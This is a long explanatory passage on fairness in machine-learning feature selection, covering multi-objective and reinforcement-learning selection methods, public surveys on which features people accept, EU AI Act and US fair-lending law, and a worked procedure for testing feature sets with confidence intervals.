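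A search that minimises only SPD will tend to find models that approve everyone, because their SPD is zero, the smallest possible gap. In their second experiment, Rehman and colleagues therefore used the NSGA-II algorithm to optimise F1 and SPD together. It returns a Pareto front, the set of solutions that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. A model that approves everyone stays on the front unless another subset also has an SPD of zero and a higher F1. On German Credit, the fairest subsets for logistic regression and the support vector machine again had an F1 of 0.82 and an SPD of zero.

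At the other end of the front, the subsets with the highest F1 produced a wider gap than using all the features in four of the six cases, and the same gap in the other two. For the support vector machine on German Credit, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and SPD from 0 to 0.045, presumably because the model now refused some people. Any useful compromise would have to be between the two ends of the front.

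Even the small gaps are uncertain. The search scored its subsets on held-out data, and the paper describes no further test set, so some subsets may have scored well by chance. The German Credit data also don't reliably identify a borrower's sex, so a gender gap of exactly zero there means little.

A simple safeguard is to compare every selected model with one that gives everyone the same answer. On German Credit, Galhotra and colleagues' classifiers do slightly better than such a model, with an accuracy between 0.73 and 0.76.

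### Other ways to combine the two objectives

In *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, Belitz, Jiang and Bosch chose the features that maximised AUC minus a weighted penalty for unfairness. They tested this method on four datasets with six definitions of unfairness. As the penalty's weight increased, the method selected sensitive and unfair features less often.

AUC is a better choice than accuracy here because a model that can't rank people gets only 0.5, whatever share of them have the favourable outcome. But a large enough weight on unfairness still favours such a model. For example, a model with an AUC of 0.75 and an unfairness of 0.20 scores lower than a constant model, which has an unfairness of 0, once the weight exceeds 1.25.

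Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2025) add a third objective, low model complexity. They tested their method, MOFS, on 15 datasets against three alternatives, including IBM's fairness toolkit. Smaller models are easier to check and need less computation, but this objective gives almost empty feature sets a second advantage, so it is even more important to compare them with a constant model.

A team can combine models instead of committing to a single feature subset. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) describes, as one option, averaging the scores of an accurate model and a fairer one, which may use a restricted feature set. With fixed weights, the gap between groups' average scores is the same weighted average of the two models' gaps, so the team can adjust it gradually by changing the weights. The gap in approval rates may change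 less smoothly, because it depends on who crosses the cut-off.

### Ranking features with HEFR

Meng and colleagues, whose replication found that adding features reduced fairness, also developed a feature-ranking method called HEFR. It scores each non-sensitive feature by its estimated contribution to performance minus a weighted estimate of its contribution to unfairness. It then removes features step by step, checking the remaining set on validation data as it goes. A team can use the resulting ranking to choose the smallest set that matches the full model on both performance and fairness.

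They report that about 10% of the features can be enough. This is less of a reduction than the percentage suggests, because their version of COMPAS has 399 non-sensitive features. The original data have far fewer columns, so most of these features are probably yes-or-no indicators for individual values, such as one for each type of charge. Dropping 90% of them may mean ignoring rare charges, and the court would still have to record the charge.

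Matching the full model is also a different goal from making it fairer. If the full model has an EOD of −0.30, a subset that matches it will have about the same gap. HEFR may still save money, and a smaller feature set is easier to check for proxies.

### Repairing or building features

Deleting a proxy also deletes whatever useful information it contains. *Training data debugging for the fairness of machine learning software* (2022) proposes LTDD, a method that tries to remove only the biased part of a feature. It uses linear regression to estimate how much of the feature's value the sensitive attribute explains, and subtracts that part. On nine datasets with three kinds of classifier, LTDD improved fairness more than four other methods did, and reduced performance by a similar amount or less. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also adjust the data, by tuning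 its correlations.

The loan example shows a limit of subtraction. Code high savings as 1 and low savings as 0. The average is 0.7 in the privileged group and 0.3 in the unprivileged group, and the repair subtracts each group's average from its members' values. A linear model trained on the repaired feature gives these scores:

| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| High savings | 0.61 | 0.77 |
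| Low savings | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The average score is now 0.50 in both groups, but the bank still approves everyone with high savings and nobody else, so SPD is still −0.40. Each of the four repaired values also occurs in only one group, so a decision tree could use them to identify a borrower's group perfectly. These problems would usually be smaller for a feature with many possible values, such as income, but the bank would still need to know each applicant's group to do the subtraction.

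Building new features is another option. Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan (2021), in *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness*, generate new features from the existing ones and then search for a subset that is both accurate and fair. They report that on three well-known datasets, their method was more accurate than other fairness methods, with similar or better fairness.

For example, suppose one group typically earns €4,000 a month and owes €1,200 in monthly payments, while the other earns €2,000 and owes €600. Income and debt each reveal the group, but the ratio of debt to income is 30% in both groups. If repayment depends mainly on that ratio, the bank can use it instead of the two original columns. A new feature can also make the group easier to identify, as the passengers' titles do in the Titanic data. Each new feature also gives the search another chance to find a small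 gap by luck, so a team that builds many features needs more data to check the result.

### Selecting features by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Khadka and Paudel (2025), in *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection*, trained an agent to add or remove one feature at a time from a loan-default model. After each step, it received a reward with five parts:

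- the model's AUC
- a fixed penalty for each feature on a list of biased ones, here including age, gender and marital status
- a smaller penalty for features related to those on the list
- a penalty for using fewer than 8 or more than 20 features
- a bonus for preferred features, such as total income and the amount of credit

Khadka and Paudel used data from the lender Home Credit with 742,935 rows and 158 features. The agent selected eight features, and they report that the resulting model was more accurate and less biased than a logistic regression and a random forest.

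The result on bias is limited because the bias score adds up penalties for the features in the model instead of comparing outcomes between groups. In the paper's example, a model with age, education and income gets 8 points for age, 2 for education because of its connection with age, and none for income. The agent earned more reward by avoiding these points, so a low score mainly shows that the training worked. The experiment doesn't show whether the model approved women and men at similar rates or made similar errors about them.

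If the reward uses the same 8 points, it also effectively bans the listed features, since AUC can't rise by more than 1. That would be fairness through unawareness with an extra penalty for suspected proxies. Khadka and Paudel warn that income can be a proxy for a sensitive attribute, yet their reward includes a bonus for selecting it.

### What a team has to supply

These methods do not require a complete causal graph, which few organisations have, but they all require information or judgements that a team may lack.

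| Method | Where it needs the sensitive attribute | What people have to decide | Does it use recorded outcomes to judge features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqSel and GrpSel | Training data | Which features are admissible | Only in phase two |
| Information scores | Training data | The weight on discrimination | Yes |
| Search by F1 and SPD | Data used to score the subsets | Which point on the front to choose | For F1 only |
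| HEFR | Data used to measure fairness | The weight on unfairness | Yes |
| LTDD | Training data, and each new applicant | How to model the link with the group | No |
| Reinforcement-learning selector | Training data, to find related features | Which features are biased or desirable | For AUC only |

Some methods also rely on assumptions that the team can't fully check. The information scores assume that the sensitive attribute affects the outcome only through the features. This assumption fails in the earlier hiring example, where managers favoured men directly. Galhotra and colleagues' proofs assume that no relationships in the data cancel out. If some did, two features could each look unrelated to the group but reveal it in combination. SeqSel tests features one at a time, so it would admit both.

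Biased labels affect the methods differently. In the earlier example where staff wrongly recorded some repayers as defaulters, the bank could use either the staff's risk flag or real repayment behaviour. The information scores would rank the flag higher whatever the weight, because the two features get the same discrimination score and the flag predicts the records better. A search by accuracy and SPD would return both features as alternatives, because the flag gives better accuracy and real behaviour gives better SPD.

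Unless the bank had declared the flag admissible, SeqSel would reject it and admit real behaviour. But it would reject the flag even if the records were correct.

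## Which features are people and laws willing to accept?

Several of the methods in the previous section require someone to decide first which features are admissible, biased or desirable. Surveys show which features the public might accept, and the law limits which ones a bank or a court may use. Most Americans in these surveys objected to predicting crime from race, but many were more willing to accept it when told it might improve the predictions or help Black defendants. None of the main EU or US rules on the subject requires organisations to test every feature, though some give them good reasons to do so.

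### Judging a model by its inputs

SPD, EOD and AOD measure the results of decisions. Process fairness, also called procedural fairness, is about how decisions are made. On this view, using some features is wrong whatever the approval rates are. In the loan example, the model that uses savings and the model that uses both savings and group approve the same 100 people, so every outcome metric is the same. An applicant could still object to the second model because it uses their group. People can also object to features that aren't sensitive attributes. For example, a bank might use the debts of customers' friends to predict defaults equally well for everyone, and many customers would still think that unfair.

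In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues define the process fairness of a feature set as the share of people who consider every feature in it fair to use. If *U* is everyone surveyed and *U_f* is the people who accept feature *f*, then for a feature set *F*:

$$\text{process fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}$$

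Suppose 80 of 100 customers accept the use of savings and 60 accept the use of age. If all 60 also accept savings, the set of both features scores 0.60. If the 20 who object to savings all accept age, only 40 people accept both, and the set scores 0.40. Adding a feature can never raise the score, and a model with no features scores 1, so this measure also needs to be read alongside accuracy.

The researchers recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had 200 of them judge each of the nine features from the COMPAS data. The features covered the defendant's prior offences, current charge, juvenile record, age, sex and race. The workers said whether each feature was fair to use, whether it would be fair to use if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair to use if it made one group more likely to be wrongly rated as high-risk.

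The workers considered the current charge and prior offences the fairest features, followed by the juvenile record, and then age, sex and race. Higher accuracy made features more acceptable and greater disparity made them much less acceptable, but the ranking stayed the same. Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal ones did, and changed their minds less when a feature increased disparity.

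Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues had already asked 100 workers similar questions for *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016). The table gives the share who considered each feature fair.

| Feature | If it makes Black people more likely to be rated high-risk | With no further information | If it makes predictions more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 71% | 86% | 92% |
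| Degree of the charge | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 53% | 65% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| Age | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Gender | 24% | 26% | 55% |
| Race | 17% | 21% | 42% |

The prospect of more accurate predictions raised support most for the least popular features. It turned a minority in favour of using gender into a majority, and doubled support for using race. But the question didn't specify how much accuracy would improve, and people may have imagined a large improvement. In Yang and Dobbie's New York data, including race improved accuracy very little.

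### What restricting the features costs

In both studies, the researchers trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine features. In the 2016 study, the most accurate model was right 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of the workers accepted all of its features. Prior offences was the most accepted feature, at 95% of workers, and a model that used only that feature was right 63.0% of the time. A model with no features was right 55.6% of the time, so using only prior offences lost about 40% of the most accurate model's improvement over no features.

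In the 2018 study, relaxing the limit so that up to 55% of workers could object to a feature set brought age into the best subset and raised accuracy sharply. Relaxing the limit further barely helped. On this dataset, a court could leave out sex and race with little loss of accuracy, but it would lose much more by leaving out age.

Feature sets with high process fairness also had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white defendants. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found the same in data on New York police stops, where the model predicted whether someone was carrying an illegal weapon. Their explanation is that the features people accepted had little correlation with race, and they caution that this may not hold elsewhere.

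Even the COMPAS results call for caution. The most accepted feature, prior offences, was one of the two that contributed most to the racial gap in Khodadadian and colleagues' model. Models with high process fairness also tend to have few features and low accuracy, and this alone can keep gaps small.

### Why people disagree about features

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues asked 576 people whether it was fair to use ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions, including substance abuse, school grades and friends' criminal records. A majority considered half of them unfair to use.

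The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain these judgements:

- whether the feature is reliable, relevant or private
- whether the person chose it
- whether it causes crime, or traps people in a vicious cycle
- whether it results from membership of a sensitive group, or creates unequal outcomes

In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their answers, far more often than anything related to discrimination. A simple model could predict more than 85% of people's fairness judgements from how they rated a feature on the eight properties. The two properties related to discrimination didn't contribute significantly to these predictions.

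Most of the disagreement was about facts, such as whether a feature causes crime, and people who agreed on the facts tended to reach the same verdict. The researchers hope that data could settle some of these disputes. This seems realistic for disputes about whether a feature is reliable, but it is much harder to establish whether living in an unsafe neighbourhood causes someone to reoffend. People may also rate a feature as irrelevant because they already dislike it.

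*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) criticises definitions based only on input features, because they ignore how the model uses those features. In the earlier hiring example, many people might accept work history as a feature, but not a model that penalises career gaps only because most people with gaps are women, whom managers used to reject.

### When blinding hurts the group it is meant to protect

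The Mechanical Turk surveys covered features that increase disparity, but not features that reduce it. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers studied the second kind in 2020 with a representative sample of 1,009 US adults. Half the participants chose between two tools for deciding which defendants to release before trial, one that used the defendant's race and one that didn't. The other half made the same choice about gender.

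Without further information, 90% of participants preferred the race-blind tool and 65% preferred the gender-blind one. Another group first read a short passage about how blinding can cause harm. In the version about race, some experts argued that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so the same number of prior arrests indicates a lower risk for a Black defendant. A race-blind tool would not account for this and would overestimate his risk.

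After reading the passage, people were close to neutral on average, on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to +3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses race). The passage removed the preference for blinding without creating a clear one for using race. A further 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers reacted similarly.

Other participants saw each tool's release rates instead. The blind tool always released half of the Black defendants and half of the white ones, while the race-aware tool released between 30% and 70% of the Black defendants. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants the race-aware tool released. When that share was below half, participants answered almost exactly like those who had received no information. This suggests that people normally assume using race will hurt Black defendants.

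But none of these numbers changed people's choices as much as the passage did. Nyarko and colleagues suggest that people found its examples easier to relate to. Another possible reason is that the passage implied the race-aware tool was more accurate, whereas the numbers only covered releases. Many people who chose that tool after reading the passage wrote that it would make better predictions, and almost none wrote that it would release more Black defendants. The experiment can't fully separate these motives.

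The passage also described the blind tool as discriminatory without giving any counterargument. The group that received no information had only 126 people. If they were split evenly between race and gender, the 90% and 65% are each based on about 63. The effect of the passage was clear for race but only just statistically significant for gender (p = 0.048).

Both research teams found that many people consider a feature's effects when judging whether it is fair. A bank that asks its customers which features are fair should therefore tell them how each one affects accuracy and each group's approvals, because their answers may change once they know. Nyarko and colleagues suggest training a model with and without the sensitive attribute, and using the attribute only if it benefits the disadvantaged group. They add that it is unclear whether US law would allow this.

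### What EU law requires and permits

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data practices of a provider (the organisation that develops the system) have to cover:

- its design choices
- its assumptions about what the data measure
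- possible biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them
- gaps in the data that prevent it from complying

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The duty to consider assumptions matters when a label is a proxy for something else, as re-arrest is for reoffending in COMPAS.

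These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

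These duties apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank might therefore avoid the duties by keeping an old model unchanged, since a major revision of the model's features could make them apply.

The permission to use sensitive data for finding and correcting bias already applies. It is in Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, and covers "special categories" of personal data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank doesn't need Article 4a to compare approvals for men and women, though ordinary data protection law still applies. To use ethnicity, it has to meet several conditions:

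- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The bank limits reuse of the data, replaces names with codes where appropriate, and controls and documents access.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

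Providers of high-risk systems already had a similar permission, and Article 4a extends it to organisations that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. It "does not create any obligation" to look for bias in these additional cases. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, and the final text includes that condition.

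The conditions could make some kinds of testing difficult. If a bank deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a model, it may have to collect the data again to check the next version. The ban on sharing could complicate outside audits, such as the one in which Statistics Netherlands linked DUO's records to countries of birth. Deletion would also be hard to reconcile with a method such as LTDD, which requires information about every new applicant's group.

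### US law: using an attribute and causing a disparity

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute, for example by using race as a feature in a credit model. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule, such as one based on postcodes, disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Removing race from the feature set addresses only disparate treatment, although a lender that deliberately picks a proxy to exclude a group still discriminates intentionally.

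The Constitution applies when the government itself uses a sensitive attribute. A policy that uses race needs a compelling reason and must be narrowly tailored to it, while the standard for gender is somewhat lower. University admissions were the best-known exception for race until the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. When the Wisconsin court allowed gender in COMPAS scores, it considered only the defendant's right to due process and did not decide whether using gender violated equal protection.

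The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders. Until July 2026, the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, indicated that the Act might prohibit disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. A disparate-impact case typically has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a neutral practice disadvantages their group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
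3. The practice can still be unlawful if another one would meet that need with less disparity.

The third step gave lenders a reason to search for "less discriminatory alternatives". They retrain a model with different features or settings and look for a version that predicts about as well but has a smaller gap. Suppose a lender's model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an SPD of −0.20. When the lender retrains it without the applicant's time at their current address, accuracy is still 0.80 and SPD is −0.14. The lender would struggle to explain why it needs that feature. If accuracy had dropped to 0.77, it could argue that the additional defaults would be too expensive, though no fixed number determines how much accuracy it has to give up.

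The result also depends on the metric. These cases usually start from approval rates, so a search could exclude a feature that helps creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group. The rent records in the earlier example with unequal base rates were such a feature.

Searching for alternatives may create a legal risk, because the lender has to consider race when it compares models. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a fire department discarded the results of a promotion test because no Black candidate scored high enough. The Supreme Court sided with the firefighters who would have been promoted. Experts disagree about what the ruling means for algorithms. Nyarko and colleagues point out that a developer can compare models on historical data before using any of them, so no one loses a result they have already earned.

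### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed with a rule on lending, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, according to Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

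According to an article on Mondaq, the rule deletes Regulation B's references to an "effects test" and states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. KPMG (2026) reports that the CFPB argues that discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic doesn't refer to the effects of an action. The rule also restricts special credit programmes that for-profit lenders could use to deliberately help underserved groups.

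The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

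The new rule leaves disparate impact in place under some other federal laws. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. A mortgage lender still has a stronger legal reason than a credit-card company to look for less discriminatory alternatives, and state laws may give both further reasons.

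### Does any of this require a test of each feature?

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Test of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required, but examining the data for bias may imply one |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Applies now | Permits the use of sensitive data for such a test |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | No disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB | Not required, apart from a restriction on age |
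| Title VII | Disparate-impact claims remain possible | Not required in advance, but a lawsuit may call for one |

The AI Act also requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, must include the reasons behind key design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" includes input features, a provider has to explain why each feature matters, but it could do so without measuring how each one affects different groups.

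Regulation B has long allowed statistically sound credit models to use age, but not to count it against applicants aged 62 or over. A lender can check this in a simple points system by reading the points given for age, but with a more complex model it would have to vary the applicant's age and compare the predictions.

Under Title VII, people who claim disparate impact normally have to identify the particular practice that caused it. For a hiring model, that could mean retraining it without a suspected feature to see whether the disparity shrinks. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Overlapping proxies, such as career gaps and part-time work in the earlier hiring example, could lead to a dispute over whether the features can be separated, because removing either one leaves most of the reconstructed bias in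 place.

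## How is a feature set tested for fairness?

The main EU and US rules don't set out a method for testing features, so a team that wants a test has to design its own. It can examine the data before training a model, or train models with and without a feature and compare their decisions. Examining the data takes less work, but the team needs a trained model to see what would happen to applicants.

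### Testing the data before the model

In their survey of 100 papers, Chen and colleagues call checks on the training data "data testing" and divide them into three kinds:

- Checks for feature bias look for features that could make a model unfair.
- Checks for label bias look for wrongly recorded outcomes. In a common version, researchers train one model on each group, apply both models to everyone, and suspect any label where the two disagree.
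- Checks for selection bias look for distortions in who ended up in the data. Some researchers compare the groups' base rates, and others expect equal numbers of rows from each group.

The checks for label and selection bias can easily raise false alarms. If women with a given criminal record reoffend less than men with the same record, separate models may make different predictions even though every label is correct. A gap in base rates, such as 0.60 versus 0.40 in the loan data, may also reflect a real difference.

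Chen and colleagues argue for testing features because Zhang and Harman found that the choice of features has a large effect on fairness. They also cite Amazon's same-day delivery service, which in 2016 turned out to disadvantage neighbourhoods with many Black residents. The model behind it used zip codes but not race. Both are good reasons to test features, but Zhang and Harman trained models on their feature sets, so their experiment doesn't show that anyone could have picked out the harmful features from the data alone.

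### Two definitions of a biased feature

Researchers disagree about what makes a feature biased. In some of the studies that Chen and colleagues review, a feature is biased if it correlates with the sensitive attribute, and in others if it lies on a causal path to an unfair outcome. To apply the causal definition, researchers draw a graph of which variables influence which, then distinguish the direct path between the sensitive attribute and the outcome from the indirect paths through other features.

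The table applies both definitions to features from earlier examples. The last column gives each feature's effect on a model that doesn't use the sensitive attribute.

| Feature | Correlates with the group? | On a causal path from the group to the recorded outcome? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | Yes | No | Reproduces 36% of the managers' bias |
| Credit test that is less accurate for one group | No | No | Opens an EOD gap of 0.30 |
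| Rent record | Yes | No | Closes that gap |
| Savings | Yes | Probably | Moves SPD from 0 to −0.40 |

The causal definition does not cover career gaps because the managers ignored them. The credit test does harm without meeting either definition, and the rent record does good despite meeting the first one.

The causal definition also requires the team to judge which causal paths are unfair. Savings probably help people repay, for example, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a path through savings is unfair. Correlation is easier to check, so it is the more practical way to identify suspect features. The team then has to retrain the model to decide what to do about them.

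### A procedure in eight steps

A bank could test its feature set as follows:

1. Fix the groups, metrics and tolerances before looking at any results.
2. Record where each feature comes from, what it measures, and how often it is missing in each group.
3. Try to predict the sensitive attribute from each feature alone and from all of them together.
4. Retrain the model with features removed and added, both singly and in related groups.
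5. Repeat the comparisons with different random seeds, training samples, kinds of model, cut-offs and time periods.
6. Confirm the few results that matter on data that played no part in the earlier steps.
7. Record the decision, the reasons for it, and every comparison, including the ones that didn't affect it.
8. Test again when a feature, its source or its definition changes.

The bank chooses its metric and limits before testing because, once it has seen the results, it will be tempted to choose the metric on which its model looks best. Suppose it wants an EOD between −0.05 and +0.05 and will accept a loss of up to 0.01 in accuracy. No formula produces these numbers. Chen and colleagues consider a required difference of exactly zero too strict, and say that a suitable threshold is hard to determine.

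The bank should also decide which kinds of loan to examine separately. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes an earlier study of US mortgage applications in which race seemed to have little influence overall but a strong influence among applications for large loans.

### Sources and missing values

Missing data can act as a proxy for group membership. Suppose employment history is missing for 25% of the unprivileged group and 5% of the privileged group. If the groups are the same size, five in six of the people with missing histories belong to the unprivileged group. A model can then use the missing value as a clue to someone's group, whatever the recorded histories contain.

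*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, gives the illustrative case of a hospital that uses a model to estimate which patients are safe to discharge, based partly on their medical records. Poorer patients tend to have shorter records because they have had less access to care. The model treats a short record as a sign of low risk, so the hospital may send these patients home too soon.

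In another of their cases, a cervical screening programme selects patients whose records are marked "female", so it misses transgender men who need screening but have changed the sex on their record. The column has no missing values, so the designers would have noticed the problem only by asking what it measured.

### Predicting the sensitive attribute

*FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) looks for proxies by training a simple model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features. The model is a regression or a decision tree because people can read its weights or rules. On the Adult dataset, the rules showed that men were more likely to have large capital gains and long working hours.

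This check probably missed the strongest proxy. Peng and colleagues removed every categorical column without a natural order from their version of Adult, presumably including family relationship, where the values "husband" and "wife" come close to revealing a person's sex. A bank should run the check on exactly the columns its model will receive.

FairMask also uses the predictions to make decisions fairer, by giving the classifier each person's predicted sex instead of their real one. On Adult, this reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.24 to 0.06, with F1 unchanged at 0.61 (medians over 20 runs). But when Peng and colleagues shuffled the sex column at random instead, the gap fell to 0.04 and F1 to 0.57. Most of the improvement in fairness therefore seems to have come from hiding people's real sex rather than from the proxies the method had identified.

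Checking features one at a time understates how well they predict a protected attribute together. In the hiring example, a career gap alone predicts an applicant's sex with an AUC of 0.80, and so does past part-time work. Together, they reach 0.90. The accuracy of predicting sex stays at 80%, so a team that measured only accuracy would miss the difference. A high AUC doesn't mean the model has a fairness gap between groups, as Ceccon and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

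*A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting* (Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, 2023) proposes a way to screen for sensitive features without training a model. The method measures the statistical dependence, linear or non-linear, between each candidate attribute and the label, and counts an attribute as sensitive if its dependence is at least the median for all the features. On four datasets, stronger dependence went with larger gaps in the models' results, and several attributes that researchers usually treat as sensitive produced no notable gap.

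Pelegrina and colleagues conclude that there is no need to prohibit such attributes. This goes too far, because the screen would have missed the gap in the credit-test example, where both groups repaid at the same rate. The median is also an arbitrary cut-off, since about half of the features will reach it in any dataset.

### Testing the whole set at once

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2025) tests a whole feature set with conditional mutual information, which measures how much a person's group reveals about the outcome once all the features are known. If it is zero, leaving the group out of the model loses no information about the outcome.

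Conditional mutual information can be zero even when the gap in decisions is large. On data about law students, Rudoler and colleagues estimated it at 0.0001, with an interval that included zero, but the predicted pass rate was about 23 percentage points higher for white students than for others. The loan example has the same pattern. Among borrowers with high savings, 71% of the privileged group repaid, compared with 67% of the unprivileged group. Among those with low savings, the rates were 33% and 29%. The conditional mutual information is only about 0.001, but the model that uses savings has an SPD of −0.40.

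A low value is therefore a reason to leave the sensitive attribute out of the model, but not to stop testing. Rudoler and colleagues also warn that their usual confidence intervals aren't justified when the true value is zero, the case a bank would most like to confirm.

### Removing features singly and together

When two proxies overlap, each can hide the other's effect in an ablation. The table shows this for the hiring model, where the two proxies are career gaps and past part-time work. They overlap only partly in the middle column, as before, and apply to exactly the same people in the last column.

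| Features removed | Gap in average scores, overlapping proxies | Gap in average scores, identical proxies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.106 | 0.072 |
| Career gap | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Part-time work | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If two features are identical proxies, removing either one changes nothing, so a team that tested only single removals would clear both. Adding features one at a time to a model that has neither would expose them, because each opens a gap of 0.072 on its own. The team should also remove related features together, such as everything it derives from an address. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so the team has to choose these groups using the proxy check and its knowledge of where the columns come from.

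Atif and Giudici report that Hurlin and colleagues found that removing a suspect variable from a credit model and retraining it didn't necessarily restore fairness and could greatly reduce accuracy, partly because correlated variables took its place. In some cases, keeping the trained model and neutralising the variable when scoring applicants worked better, with little loss of performance. Pope and Sydnor's method treats the sensitive attribute in a similar way.

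In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), Hurlin and colleagues traced a decision tree's unfairness to six variables. Five were ordinary lending information: the loan's duration and purpose, and the applicant's credit history, savings and account status. The sixth, whether the applicant had a telephone, was much less correlated with gender and repayment than the other five, so a screen based on correlation could easily have missed it.

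Atif and Giudici removed features from models of US mortgage decisions and tested the remaining unfairness with a permutation test on the distribution of the models' prediction errors. Such a test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. The errors differed significantly between groups for all four kinds of model, and the results of removing features suggested that no single feature was responsible.

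### A worked comparison

Suppose a bank's test data contain 200 creditworthy applicants from the unprivileged group and 400 from the privileged group. The bank retrains its model without one feature and applies both versions to the same people.

| Creditworthy applicants | Unprivileged group | Privileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 400 |
| Approved with the feature | 140 (0.70) | 320 (0.80) |
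| Gain approval without it | 10 | 4 |
| Lose approval without it | 2 | 4 |
| Approved without it | 148 (0.74) | 320 (0.80) |

The original model has an EOD of 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. EOD is a difference between two proportions, so the bank can use the standard formula for its 95% confidence interval:

$$-0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{400}} = -0.10 \pm 0.075$$

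Meding and Hagendorff use this type of interval for group metrics in *Fairness Hacking* (2023). AOD needs a different calculation because it averages two such differences.

Without the feature, EOD is −0.06, a rise of 0.04. If the bank treated the two results as coming from different people, the interval for this change would run from −0.06 to 0.14, and the bank couldn't rule out that removal had made no difference. But they are the same people, and most of them got the same decision twice, so only those whose decision changed matter. If *g* people in a group of *n* gain approval and *l* lose it, the variance of the change in that group's true positive rate is:

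$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+l}{n} - \left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]$$

This gives 0.000292 for the unprivileged group and 0.000050 for the privileged group. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 0.0185, and the paired 95% interval for the change runs from about 0.004 to 0.076.

The bank has fairly good evidence that the gap narrowed, but the result is fragile. If one more creditworthy person in the unprivileged group had lost approval, the interval would have included zero. It is unclear whether the new model meets the bank's tolerance of ±0.05, because the interval for its EOD runs from −0.13 to +0.01 and so includes values both inside and outside that tolerance.

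If the test data contained 600,000 creditworthy applicants instead of 600, an EOD of −0.003 would be statistically significant, although hardly anyone would think it important. The bank therefore needs to set a tolerance as well as run a significance test.

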